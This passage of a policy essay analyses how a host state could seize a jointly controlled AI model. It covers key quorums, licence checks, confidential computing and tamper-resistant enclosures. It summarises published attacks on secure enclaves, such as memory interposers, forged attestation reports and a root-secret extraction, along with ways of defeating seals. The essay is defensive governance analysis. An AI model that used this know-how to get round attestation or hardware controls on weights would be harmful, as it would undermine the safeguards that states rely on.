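|---|---|---|
| 40,000 Rubins (the whole site) | about 6 hours | about 4 days |
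| 72 Rubins (one rack) | about 4½ months | more than 6 years |

Therefore, if A can defeat a licence check on only a few dozen accelerators at a time, the check would be a serious obstacle to training a frontier model, but it would hardly prevent A from running a stolen one.

The times in the table cover only the final run and assume full speed and no faults. A would also need training data, preliminary experiments and a competent team. But some of A's engineers have presumably worked on the joint project, so they would know which methods succeeded and which failed, and B and C can't use encryption to keep that knowledge from A.

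A might not have to wait for the seizure to train a replacement model. Forethought's draft treaty requires approval for training runs above 10^27 operations, though the project could revise this threshold later. That is ten times the number of operations used to train most of the 2026 Claude models, so under the initial rule A could train a capable replacement at home without breaking the treaty. A could probably also find accelerators without licence checks. Petrie and Aarne estimate that accelerators with built-in controls would take between 3.7 and 7.9 years to replace those without them in frontier development, counting from when a manufacturer starts work on them.

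### When the keys still bind

How much protection the keys provide depends on the state of the system when A acts. The table below assumes that engineers trained the model outside A and delivered it encrypted, that A holds one key of a two-of-three quorum, and that A has not already made a secret copy.

| State of the system | Keep using the running copy | Take readable weights | Alter the model | Run or train another model |
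|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored encrypted, never opened in A | Keys prevent it | Keys prevent it | Keys prevent it | Only a licence check can prevent it |
| Loaded and running | Possible until any licence runs out | Only the hardware prevents it | Only the hardware prevents it, including any check for signed code | Only a licence check can prevent it |
| Powered off after use | Keys prevent a restart, if A has no file key | Keys prevent it, if A has no file key | Keys prevent it, if A has no file key | Only a licence check can prevent it |

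Cryptography provides all the protection in the top row, except in the last column. It provides most of the protection in the bottom row, because an accelerator's memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off. Only the encrypted file on the disk then remains, unless somebody has also stored the file key.

If the file key is stored on site, A needs the quorum only once. The temptation to store it is strong, because machines fail and need restarting, and a stored key lets technicians reload the model without contacting officials in two other countries. B and C should insist that the file key is erased whenever the machines lose power and that every reload needs their approval, even though this will slow recovery from faults.

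A can also choose when to act, and would do best to wait until B or C has approved a long session, then seize the system while it is running and keep the power on. B and C would prefer short sessions and frequent shutdowns, but a valuable AI system is likely to run around the clock, so A will usually find it loaded.

### Staff and spare parts

A could probably keep most of a seized system's accelerators running for a year without foreign engineers and spare parts, though B and C may hope that the system would decay sooner. Meta's Llama 3 run, which used 16,000 accelerators, was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Even if each interruption had permanently destroyed one accelerator and Meta had no spares, it would have lost 3 per cent of them in that time, and about 20 per cent in a year.

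Faults also do less harm when A is running a model than when it is training one. In a large training run, thousands of accelerators work in step, so one failure can halt them all. Copies of a finished model run separately, so if one group of four accelerators fails, the other 9,999 groups keep running. But a failed cooling system or power transformer could stop thousands of accelerators at once, and A might not be able to make a replacement. Harris and Harris found that even the United States relies on Chinese manufacturers for key data-centre components and would need years to move production home.

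An embargo would do more to stop A's data centre from growing. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued, and A's site was the largest in the world on the day of the seizure but grew no further, it would have half the capacity of the largest site after seven months and a quarter after 14. The accelerators would remain useful for longer. Petrie and Aarne cite an Epoch estimate that a generation of accelerators stays useful for frontier development for 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor launches.

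The loss of staff is harder to assess. A needs technicians and operators to use the model it has, and researchers to improve it. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI tools made engineering at leading companies 1.6 times faster but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times faster, because progress also depends on other kinds of work and on computing power for experiments. On those figures, losing its foreign researchers would slow A's progress considerably. But AI is taking over more of the work. In an essay cited by Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence*, Anthropic reports that Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase. A joint model good enough to be worth seizing can probably also do some of the missing researchers' work.

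## Hardware roots of trust and physical attacks on them

Once a machine in A decrypts the weights, B's and C's keys no longer protect them. So before B and C release the file key, they want to know that the machine will keep the weights from A. Chipmakers sell a partial solution called confidential computing, which relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor meant to hide data and code even from the machine's operator. In a process called remote attestation, the chip also signs a report of its hardware and the software it is running, which a distant party can check before sending anything secret.

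A signature check inside an accelerator runs on A's machines, so A can try to remove it. Attestation has the clear advantage that B and C check the reports on their own computers at home and withhold the file key if they find a problem. A can't tamper with that check and can only try to fool it with a false report.

### From the fuses to the file key

AMD, Intel and NVIDIA chips differ in detail but go through much the same steps. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes AMD's version, which protects a whole virtual machine, a computer simulated in software that may share a physical server with others.

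The hardware root of trust is a key and a small set of functions built into the chip, on which its other security checks rest. During manufacture, AMD burns a secret number into microscopic fuses. The chip derives its signing key from this number, and AMD issues a certificate for the matching public key. As long as nobody else has the secret, a valid signature proves that a genuine AMD chip produced the report. B and C have to trust that AMD's factory hasn't built in a backdoor and that AMD's staff will protect the company's own keys. This may be a lot to ask, because AMD, Intel and NVIDIA are all American companies. If A is the United States, its government might order one of them to certify a false key, and A would then not need a physical attack.

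The AMD chip also uses signed start-up software. A small security processor on the chip starts before the main cores do. Its first program is in read-only memory, which nobody can change after manufacture. This program checks AMD's signature on the next one before running it, and each later program does the same for the one after it. B and C learn that the security software came from AMD, but they have to trust that AMD's programmers left no serious flaws in it.

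AMD expects some flaws, so it ties the signing key to the software version, as Shen and Qin (2026) explain in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*. In simplified form, the chip starts with the fused secret, S255, and hashes it to get S254, then hashes S254 to get S253, and so on. The hash function is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Version 10 of the software receives only S10, from which it can calculate S9 and everything below, but not S11, so someone who breaks into version 10 cannot sign as version 11. If AMD repairs a flaw in version 11, B and C can insist on a report signed with version 11's key.

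Working memory is on separate modules that plug into the motherboard, so data has to leave the processor chip to get there. The processor also encrypts everything a protected virtual machine writes to these modules and decrypts it when reading it back. The hypervisor, the program that manages the virtual machines, never has the key. Memory encryption prevents A's software from reading the data, but it doesn't itself give B and C any evidence, and they have to trust A not to interfere with the modules or the wiring.

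When the virtual machine starts, the security processor computes a hash of its initial contents, known as a measurement, and signs it as part of the report. B and C can compare the measurement with the hash of the program they approved. A match proves which program started, but not that the program is safe. If A's engineers had hidden a function in it that copies the weights to a disk, the measurement would still match. B and C therefore need to inspect the source code and build the program themselves.

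The accelerators sign reports too, so a verifier receives one report from the processor and another from the accelerator. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes tests on a server with Intel processors and eight Blackwell accelerators. The system encrypts data and commands travelling between processor and accelerator, and traffic between accelerators. In well-configured systems, this protection slowed running a model by about 1 to 3 per cent and training by 10 to 13 per cent. These slowdowns are too small to give A a good reason to refuse the protection.

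To rely on these reports, B and C must trust NVIDIA as well as the processor's maker. The reports are also incomplete. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) found that on servers with NVIDIA's B300, customers cannot yet use attestation to verify the program that manages the connections between accelerators, its settings, or the routing tables it creates. The host, which is A in the example, runs that program.

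Finally, a key-release authority, as described in NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, sends the model key only to a machine whose reports match an agreed policy. The three states could fill this role together, each applying its share of the decryption key only after making its own check. Under a two-of-three rule, however, A can skip its check and has to deceive only B or C.

### Three attacks on the memory modules

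In 2025, researchers disclosed three cheap attacks on encrypted memory. Each uses an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and the motherboard. The table covers two types of memory, DDR4 and the newer DDR5, and three protection systems. Intel's SGX protects part of a program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines.

| Attack | Target | Equipment cost | Result |
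|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | SGX and SEV-SNP, with DDR4 | Less than €50 | Access to protected memory |
| WireTap | SGX, with DDR4 | Up to about $1,000 | Protected data worked out from its encrypted form |
| TEE.fail | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Less than $1,000 | Stolen signing keys and forged reports |

The Battering RAM figures come from KU Leuven, whose researchers developed the attack with colleagues in Birmingham. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) prices the interposers for Battering RAM and WireTap at $50 to $1,000. All three attacks need access to the motherboard, and Battering RAM and TEE.fail also need control of the server's software. An outside thief would find it difficult to get both, but the server's operator already has them.

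TEE.fail is the most serious of these attacks for shared control. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) note in *TEE.fail* that earlier work had put the cost of the equipment for such an attack at around $170,000, but they built theirs from second-hand parts with tweezers and simple soldering irons. They extracted signing keys from Intel machines that had passed Intel's checks as fully up to date, and with such a key they could sign any report they liked, including one describing a protected machine that did not exist. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, quotes an account that calls it a three-minute attack, though this presumably leaves out the preparation.

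The forged reports also undermined NVIDIA's confidential computing, even though the researchers did not break into an NVIDIA chip. They took a genuine report from an accelerator in a different computer and presented it as coming from their own machine. The processor's report should have exposed the swap, but they had forged it. The combined evidence passed NVIDIA's check while the workload ran with no protection.

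In the example, A could forge a report that a protected machine was running exactly the program B and C had approved. B and C would check the signatures, find them valid, and release the file key to an ordinary computer. A would then have readable weights with the quorum's approval, and B and C might not find out for years.

A would have to prepare this attack in advance. If A seizes the data centre while the model is running on properly protected machines, it cannot then fit an interposer, because removing a memory module from a running server normally crashes it, and the server would need the file key again to restart. B and C therefore have some protection against an unplanned seizure, but much less against a government that has spent a year preparing. A needs to tamper with only one server out of thousands, and KU Leuven warns that maintenance staff could carry out Battering RAM without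 leaving a trace.

### Encryption that repeats itself

Battering RAM and TEE.fail both exploit the determinism of current memory encryption. Under a given key, the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result (Intel, 2026). Suppose a memory location holds either "yes" or "no". An observer who sees the encrypted value change and then change back knows that the original answer has returned, without decrypting anything. If the observer also learns what the answer was at one point, they can read every later value. Real data has far more possible values, but some of it, including data that a chip handles while signing, is predictable enough for an observer to build a dictionary of encrypted values and their meanings.

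Nobody has found a way to work out the memory encryption key. The encryption protects well against someone who sees the encrypted memory once, for instance by stealing a module, but it fails against someone who can watch the same addresses over time.

Intel rates the confidentiality that its memory protection provides against physical attacks as "partial". It promises no protection against replay, in which an attacker puts back old encrypted data so that the processor accepts it as current. An optional mode checks for altered data but does not stop replay.

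According to Chuang and colleagues, the earlier version of Intel's SGX for personal computers did not use repeating encryption, but it could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. Intel gave up this stronger method to protect up to a terabyte on servers. The one-terabyte model from the earlier example is about two thousand times larger than the 512 megabytes the earlier version could protect.

Adding fresh randomness each time the processor writes to memory would close this weakness, though it would use more storage and reduce speed. Programmers can already do this for a few especially sensitive values, but doing it for all memory requires new hardware. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that an update could not change the encryption in existing processors. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix, partly because Intel dropped the older method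 for performance reasons.

A quicker way to protect the weights themselves might be to let only the accelerator obtain the key, a design described in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025). The processor passes on encrypted weights that it cannot read, so watching its memory reveals nothing about them. In the system that Asad and Grunseid tested, the processor handles the weights on their way to the accelerator. The new design would help B and C considerably, provided that the accelerator's signing key and memory could withstand A. The 2025 attacks did not test the accelerator's key or its memory.

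### What the chipmakers promise

Neither AMD nor Intel regards these attacks as a failure of its product. After Battering RAM, AMD said in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) that it would not release a fix, because the attack was outside its published threat model (the list of attacks a product is meant to resist). AMD gave the same answer a month later in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), its bulletin on TEE.fail. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel also maintained its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. NVIDIA, too, states that its confidential computing does not protect against physical attack.

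Some security specialists find it hard to accept that Intel and AMD exclude physical access from their threat models. Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) quotes one of them, Moore, who was surprised that the companies would do this "when it's the entire point". Buyers could easily have thought that protection against physical access was the point too, since the industry often advertises protection from the cloud company itself.

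Excluding physical attacks from the threat model makes more sense for an ordinary cloud customer. A hospital that rents servers mainly worries about a hacker who takes over the hypervisor, a dishonest administrator, or another customer on the same machine. Encrypted memory is a strong defence against software attacks. Asad and colleagues point out that the cloud company usually has two roles. The customer distrusts it as the operator of the hypervisor but trusts it, as the owner of the building, not to attack the chips. They think the recent attacks confirm that physical attacks belong outside the threat model. A large cloud company would lose a lot of business if customers caught it soldering interposers, and no single hospital's records would be worth that risk.

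None of this reassures B and C. A houses a single system that could change the balance of power, and A may not mind losing customers. B and C need protection from the building's owner, the only party that confidential computing requires them to trust. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that the RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* requires protection against physical attack at its two highest security levels. Current server TEEs do not guarantee that protection.

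The chipmakers sometimes fix flaws they consider out of scope. Asad and colleagues report that AMD added a start-up check against BadRAM, a 2024 attack that gave the processor false information about how its memory was arranged. In August 2026, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) disclosed another attack that requires physical access and could let an attacker run unauthorised code on the security processor. AMD had already released fixes for several generations of its EPYC server processors, starting in November 2025. B and C should insist on such updates, but no update to current processors will remove the repeating encryption that made TEE.fail possible.

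### A root secret taken by software

Attackers do not always need physical access. In May 2026, Shen and Qin showed that they could use software alone to extract the root secret from Milan, the first generation of AMD processors with SEV-SNP. They could then forge a valid report for any version of the security software.

A thief who has S255 can calculate every value in the hash chain, so any new version number that AMD introduces is already compromised.

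The attack began with a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021. The flaw is in the read-only start-up program, which AMD cannot rewrite on chips it has already sold. AMD relied on the version chain to let customers reject machines running old software, but Shen and Qin used the old software to reach the root secret. When they reported this, AMD replied that one of its experts saw no need for action, because the attack depended on a vulnerability already known to the public. That reply offers B and C little reassurance, because a verifier can't tell a forged report from a genuine one, however old the flaw is.

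A's administrators could carry out such an attack without opening a server, so a seal on the case would be intact and inspectors watching the machine hall through cameras would see nothing unusual. Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack only on an old generation of chips, however, and B and C can refuse to release keys to those. This defense requires them to know about such a flaw before A uses it, which is harder because a state with its own team of chip specialists may well find one first.

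### Vouching for the building

Because current servers cannot resist physical attacks by their owners, some engineers are trying to prove where a server is. Chuang and colleagues report that some operators on blockchains now check that a chip is in a secure cloud data centre, or accept only particular processors from an approved list. These checks stop a hobbyist who attacks a server at home and pretends it belongs to a cloud company.

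TEE Anchor, which Sakurai published in September 2026, is a simple form of this defence. Each processor has a unique identity number, which the maker's certificates link to its reports. The data centre's operator signs a certificate for each processor, confirming that it manages the machine. A customer checks the processor's report as usual, then checks that the identity number in it matches the operator's certificate. If an attacker sends a report from another machine, the numbers differ. The extra check took about five milliseconds on Intel systems.

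For a bank renting servers from a reputable company, this is cheap and useful. Sakurai reasons that the more strictly an organisation guards a machine, the harder a physical attack becomes. The design explicitly excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's own machines, and makes the organisation responsible for keeping them away.

In the example, A is the organisation that issues the certificate. It could truthfully certify that a processor is in its most secure building, behind two fences and an armed guard. This security would keep out spies, thieves and, after the seizure, inspectors from B and C, but not A's own engineers. If one of those engineers had fitted an interposer, the processor's identity number would still match the one on the list, because it is the same processor.

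B and C could vouch for the servers in A themselves. Sakurai describes a rival scheme, the Proof of Cloud Alliance, in which several independent organisations keep a joint register of processors and their locations. Members witness the machines in person, attach tamper-evident radio beacons, and vote on new entries. B's and C's inspectors could keep a similar register for the data centre in A and remove any server they doubted.

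This would help while A still wanted to avoid being caught, though it would do very little after an open seizure. B and C could strike every processor in A off the register within minutes, but that would only prevent further key releases, which they could refuse anyway. A would keep any file key it already had. B and C also can't learn from the register what happened in the machine hall on the night before the inspectors arrived.

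### A console that resisted its owners

Some chips can hold out against the person who owns them. Makers of games consoles have tried for decades to stop owners from running copied games, and they have to assume that the attacker has the device at home, with plenty of time and no one watching. Microsoft's Xbox One is probably the best-known success. Pure Xbox's *The Day Has Finally Arrived Xbox One Receives Its First Major Hack* (2026) reports that it took more than 12 years for anyone to hack the console properly.

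The Xbox One, like an AMD server, has a small security processor that starts first and checks the software that follows. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One*, Microsoft reduced the first program to about 19 kilobytes of code and reviewed it heavily. The company also disabled the connections engineers normally use to inspect a chip, isolated areas of memory from one another, and added random delays so that an attacker could not easily predict when each step would happen.

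The security researcher Markus Gaasedelen finally defeated the original Xbox One's security in 2026 by briefly disturbing the chip's power supply. Two disturbances must succeed during the same start-up, and each has about a 1 per cent chance, so the attack works about once in 10,000 attempts. Finding the right settings took millions of attempts. Once the attack works, the attacker controls everything that starts afterwards and can decrypt all the console's system software. Microsoft cannot repair the flaw because it is in the permanent hardware. TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* notes that the attack is limited to the original console.

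B and C would probably need far less than twelve years to respond to a seizure. The Xbox shows that designers can do much better than current server chips when they treat the owner as the adversary from the start. It also suggests that servers use repeating encryption because of cost and speed, for customers who trusted the building's physical security, and that customers without that trust could ask for a different design.

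The comparison with game consoles, though, overstates how well AI hardware would resist a government. Console hackers are mostly hobbyists and small groups who want free games or the satisfaction of solving a puzzle. A government could put far more people and money into the attack, and because a data center has thousands of identical servers, it could work on many machines at once. If one attempt took five seconds, a million attempts would take about 58 days on one machine but about 14 hours on a hundred.

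B and C also cannot wait for the ideal chip, because designing AI servers to this standard and installing them could take most of a decade. Even then, B and C would learn how secure the design was only when somebody broke it, and if A broke it, A would have no reason to tell them.

The console let Gaasedelen try again after every failure, so each one set him back only a few seconds. A designer could take away this advantage by making the chip erase its keys when it detects an attack, which would have made each failure a much bigger setback.

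## Tamper evidence, tamper resistance and tamper response

Tamper evidence shows afterwards that somebody has opened a device, and tamper resistance makes the device hard to open in the first place. With tamper response, the device erases its secrets or disables itself when it detects an attack. Even if tamper response ruined a chip after every failed attempt, A could expect about four successes from attacking its 40,000 accelerators at the Xbox hacker's odds of one in 10,000.

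*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reserves "tamper-proof" for protection that no relevant attacker has the skill and money to defeat. By its definitions, a device that stops a criminal gang but not A's government is only tamper-resistant.

| Protection | Against a covert adversary | Against an overt adversary |
|---|---|---|
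| Tamper evidence | Deters A, if inspectors are likely to look and to recognise what they see | Stops nothing |
| Tamper resistance | Raises the cost, and the number of people who have to keep the secret | Delays A for as long as its money and skill require |
| Tamper response | Turns a failed attempt into a dead device that A has to explain | Denies A the secret or the chip, if it acts before the attacker finishes |

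B and C would want all three, but after an open seizure they would depend on resistance and response.

### Seals and cameras

Johnston (2006) explains in *New Research on Tamper-Indicating Seals* that a seal records entry but does not prevent it. Inspectors from B could fix seals over the joints of each server case, write down the serial numbers, and return later to look for damage or substitution. Petrie and Aarne think that the seals and round-the-clock cameras now used on nuclear materials would be fairly simple to adapt, especially as most data centres already have cameras. They estimate that the engineering would take two to ten person-years.

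Roger Johnston spent many years testing seals with the Vulnerability Assessment Team at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. An early study, *Vulnerability assessment of passive tamper-indicating seals*, covered 79 non-electronic seals, some in use or under consideration for nuclear security and arms control. The team learned to fool every one with quick, low-tech methods, and found that price was a poor guide to security. Johnston and Garcia's *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices* reported the same result for 94 seals, including electronic ones. By the time of a 2010 talk at the hacker conference ShmooCon, the team had studied 244 seals, 19 per cent of which played a role in nuclear safeguards. According to *it's in the way that you use it*, a logistics trade article in DC Velocity, the team had defeated all of the more than 200 seals it had tested, often in less than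 two minutes and with easily available materials.

The two-minute figure is for a practised attacker and excludes the time spent working out the method. Even so, at two minutes per accelerator, 20 people could get past the seals on all 40,000 in about nine working days. Petrie and Aarne expect that tampering with a large fraction of a data centre's accelerators would be hard to hide. They are probably right, but the difficulty would come from the cameras and the number of people involved rather than from the seals.

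An ordinary seal has to preserve the evidence of an attack until an inspector arrives, which gives the attacker time to repair the seal or replace it with a copy. *New Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, Warner and colleagues, 2006) proposes "anti-evidence" seals instead. The inspector stores a secret in the seal when fitting it, and the seal erases the secret as soon as it detects tampering. The attacker then has no mark to hide and cannot make a convincing copy without knowing the secret. Erasing the secret is a simple form of tamper response, but it only lets the inspector detect the tampering and does not protect the contents of the box.

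### What random checks can find

Suppose A has secretly opened 400 of its 40,000 accelerators, or 1 per cent, and inspectors pick 300 of the 40,000 at random to examine. Each check has a 99 per cent chance of finding an untouched device. The chance that all 300 do so is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent, so the inspectors have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one opened device. The size of the data centre hardly matters, so 300 checks would give about the same chance if A had opened 1 per cent of a million accelerators.

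This assumes that inspectors recognise every opened device, which the Los Alamos results make doubtful. The last column of the table shows what happens if they recognise only half of them.

| Accelerators opened, out of 40,000 | Chance of finding one in 300 perfect checks | Chance if inspectors recognise half |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 95% | 78% |
| 40 | 26% | 14% |
| 4 | 3% | 1.5% |

Four accelerators hold one copy of the trillion-weight model, so the bottom row applies to theft of the weights. Monthly inspections for a year would raise the 3 per cent to about 30 per cent, but only if A left the four opened devices in place. Petrie and Aarne point out that a cheat might report a few devices as lost. B and C should therefore count every accelerator at each visit and treat any missing one as opened.

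Tamper evidence depends on the inspectors coming back. The seals are in A's building, so somebody from B or C has to go there to see whether one is broken. Once A expels the inspectors, it can open every accelerator without their finding a broken seal. A can also stop the cameras from sending pictures by cutting the cable.

B and C still have the result of the last inspection. If 300 good checks found nothing a week earlier, A had probably opened fewer than 400 accelerators by then. This gives B and C some idea of how well A had prepared. But 400 accelerators are enough to run 100 copies of the model, and A can now work on the other 39,600 without hiding anything.

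### Detecting an attack from inside the box

Tamper response needs sensors. The most common is a conductive mesh, a fine pattern of wire embedded in the enclosure's walls. A circuit inside continuously measures the mesh's electrical resistance or capacitance, which changes if anyone cuts or drills through the wall. Another design fills the enclosure with radio waves and measures how they reflect, since any object that enters will disturb them. Petrie and Aarne note that researchers have so far tested one such prototype only with metal probes. Other sensors can detect radiation, laser light, abnormal voltages, and sudden changes in temperature. Several sensors that can each trigger the response are safer than one, because an attacker cannot defeat the system by disabling just one of them.

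The sensors need electricity, and A controls the building's supply, so the enclosure needs a battery. The device also has to treat a flat battery as an attack, or A could wait for it to run down. This makes storage and transport awkward. O'Gara and colleagues suggest supplying the hardware with power throughout its journey from the factory, much as shippers keep some goods refrigerated.

A physically unclonable function (PUF) can protect a device even when it has no power. Two enclosures from the same production line always differ slightly, for example in the exact electrical properties of their meshes. Each time the device starts, it measures these properties of its own enclosure and calculates a secret key from them, so it doesn't have to store the key while it is off. If someone drills through the wall while the device is off, the measurements change, the device calculates the wrong key,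 and anything encrypted under the right one stays unreadable.

A PUF is less useful while the machine is running. Calculating the key can take seconds, whereas active sensors can respond within milliseconds. A running device also already has the key in its circuits, where an attacker might read it. O'Gara and colleagues therefore describe a combined design, in which the circuit that measures the enclosure at start-up then monitors it continuously and deletes the key if the readings change. B and C would need this combination because A would probably seize the data centre with the machines running and keep the power on.

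### Disabling the chip

Erasing the keys protects the weights if the device also clears the readable copy from the accelerator's memory. Erasure doesn't stop A from loading a different model onto the accelerator. If B and C also want to deny A the computing power, the tamper response has to disable the accelerator permanently.

One method is to encrypt something the accelerator needs to work, such as its basic control software or the settings that tune its circuits, and to erase the key when the sensors detect an attack. This costs little and damages nothing. However, Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated attacker who obtained the missing software once could revive every device, and that a single disloyal employee of the manufacturer could leak it.

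Physical damage avoids this problem. Petrie and Aarne describe three ways of causing it:

- Large capacitors, charged during normal operation, discharge into the chip and burn out vulnerable circuits. Engineers could add these to existing designs.
- Antifuses are tiny links that start open and close permanently under high voltage. A designer could spread thousands or millions of them through the chip so that it works only while they are in the right pattern. They have to be part of the chip from the start.
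- A thin layer of nanothermite, a material that burns very hot and very fast, destroys the chip's surface when an electrical pulse ignites it. This is the most experimental of the three.

O'Gara and colleagues also mention acid, and a material that expands when heated and shatters the silicon. They caution that nobody has tested existing anti-tamper techniques extensively on high-performance AI chips. Most research on hardware security has dealt with smart cards and other small, low-power devices.

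A tamper response can fail even when its sensors and destructive part both work perfectly, if A separates them before the signal arrives. Designers can make this harder by placing the two close together and by having several protections check one another, so that A cannot study and defeat each one separately.

### What the highest certificate means

The best-known standard for such devices is FIPS 140-3, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology issued in 2019. It covers cryptographic modules, meaning equipment that stores and uses keys, and it has four levels. For physical security they require roughly the following:

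- Level 1 asks for ordinary production-quality components.
- Level 2 adds tamper evidence, such as seals or coatings that show damage, or locks that resist picking.
- Level 3 adds a strong enclosure, and the module must erase its secret keys if someone opens a cover or door.
- Level 4 requires the module to detect an intrusion from any direction and erase its keys immediately, even when it has no external power. It must also protect itself against abnormal voltages and temperatures.

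A level 4 certificate means that an accredited laboratory tested the module and found that it met these requirements. It gives no estimate of how long the module would resist attack by a state. The requirements also concern protecting keys, so a module that erases its keys but is otherwise undamaged can pass, whereas B and C may want the whole accelerator to stop working.

In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with the highest rating, sold by IBM and Private Machines, and knew of no public break of any of them. Researchers at Cambridge once extracted a key from an older IBM module, but they used a software flaw and didn't need to open the case. The makers publish little about their physical defences because secrecy is a common defence in this field, so outsiders cannot easily judge how good those defences are.

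Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, and that the extra cost for each further device is difficult to estimate. That cost matters a great deal to B and C, as two invented prices show. If each accelerator cost A $1 million to open, freeing all 40,000 would cost $40 billion, and A might well give up after a few hundred. At $1,000 each, the total would be $40 million, which any state could afford. Even at the higher price, A could open the four accelerators that hold the model for $4 million.

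### Heat, false alarms and repairs

A cryptographic module can sit in a closed metal box because it uses little power. NVIDIA's B200 accelerator gives off up to 1,200 watts, about as much as a small electric heater, and 72 of them in one rack give off about 86 kilowatts. A cooling system has to carry this heat through the enclosure meant to keep attackers out.

Petrie and Aarne consider putting the protective layer between the chip and its cooler, where it would have to be very thin and conduct heat extremely well. If the cooler is inside the enclosure, the wall needs openings for air or liquid. For air, they suggest a metal-coated foam that leaves no straight path into the enclosure, with radio sensors to check that nobody has altered its shape. For liquid, a sealed loop inside the enclosure could pass its heat to a second loop outside, so that no pipe runs through the wall.

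False alarms would be a nuisance with any tamper response, but with self-destruction they become very expensive. O'Gara and colleagues point out that even a low false-alarm rate per chip adds up in a large cluster. If each enclosure gave one false alarm every hundred years, a site with 40,000 enclosures would lose 400 accelerators a year, and each loss might also interrupt a training run. A failed cooling pump could be far worse if it set off the temperature sensors in a whole hall at once.

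Engineers can reduce false alarms by making the sensors less sensitive, but this also makes an attack easier. A would have an honest reason to ask for this change, and B and C could not tell whether A also wanted to make an attack easier. A graded response might help. A doubtful signal would make the device erase its keys and lock, after which inspectors could examine it and load new keys. Only a clear breach would trigger the device's destruction. But the device could then survive some of A's failed attacks, and A could learn from them.

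Repairs may be the hardest problem. Meta's Llama 3 training run stopped several times a day, often because of faulty hardware. Technicians usually open the machine to repair it, which they cannot do if the enclosure destroys its contents when opened. Petrie and Aarne suggest putting spare accelerators inside each enclosure so that it can keep working after a few fail. Assuming 5 per cent of accelerators fail each year, a sealed rack of 72 would lose about 11 in three years. Spares suit designs in which every accelerator connects through central switches, as in NVIDIA's racks. They suit Google's chips less well, because those connect in a grid, where one dead chip disrupts the routes.

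The alternative is to enclose each accelerator separately and replace the whole unit when it fails. At the same failure rate, A's technicians would remove 2,000 broken units a year. A could practise opening some of them in a laboratory, where no one would count the attempts. B and C should therefore insist on witnessing the destruction of every failed unit and checking every replacement before it is installed. Small enclosures do limit the damage from a successful attack, which would free only one accelerator instead of the 72 in a sealed rack.

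### The case for settling for evidence

Given these difficulties, Ansari argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that designers should not aim for hardware that nobody can defeat. They should ask who the attacker is, and Ansari distinguishes three tiers:

- Commercial actors want to avoid licence costs or reporting rules. They mostly attack software, and existing protections such as signed start-up code can in principle deal with them.
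- Well-resourced non-state groups can buy equipment to measure a chip's power use or disturb its voltage. They can attack selected devices, but not on an industrial scale.
- States have laboratories that can open a chip, probe its wiring and even edit its circuits.

For the first two tiers, Ansari's standard is that cheating should cost more than complying. For states, the standard is that an attack should leave evidence that can later be found by inspections, by cutting open sample chips, or by checking for gaps in a device register. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors cannot physically stop a country from diverting nuclear material but aim to detect it. Ansari reasons that even a very capable state could not afford to edit thousands of chips one by one. The greater danger from a state is a backdoor inserted during design or manufacture, because it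 would affect every chip in a production run.

This is a sensible standard for a treaty that limits training, because A would have to hide many altered accelerators from inspectors for months. B and C would have a good chance of catching A in time to respond.

It is much less convincing for a shared system that A might seize. Even if physical attacks do not scale, A needs only four accelerators. Ansari's standard also requires only that evidence can "later be detected", which may be too late if A's advantage is permanent. The IAEA, as Ansari acknowledges, depends on the consent of the country it inspects, and in 2002 North Korea removed the seals and sent the inspectors home. Ansari also rates hardware off-switches as a strong fit for international treaties, but an off-switch is of little use if A can remove it in full view. For this purpose at least, tamper evidence cannot be enough.

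Tamper evidence could still slow an open seizure. If A cannot safely experiment on the accelerators in the shared data centre beforehand, it has to practise on others elsewhere or begin after the seizure. Seals and inspections are cheap compared with a self-destructing enclosure and could give B and C some time, but B and C would need another measure to make use of it.

### Emergency destruction on the EP-3

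If automatic destruction is so difficult, B and C might prefer to post their own officers in the data centre with orders to destroy the system if A tries to take it. An incident on 1 April 2001 suggests how this could go wrong. A Chinese fighter collided with a US Navy EP-3E surveillance aircraft, which had 24 people on board, about 70 nautical miles from the Chinese island of Hainan. The damaged aircraft landed at a Chinese airfield 29 minutes later, and the crew stayed on board for roughly another 26 minutes before handing it over.

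The U.S. Navy and NSA completed a secret review that July, which The Intercept's *Snowden Documents Reveal Scope of Secrets Exposed to China* (2017) later made public. The reviewers concluded that the crew had enough time to throw every sensitive item into the sea. The crew threw some overboard, including most of the cryptographic keys, but left behind computers, tapes and documents on how the United States intercepted and analysed foreign signals.

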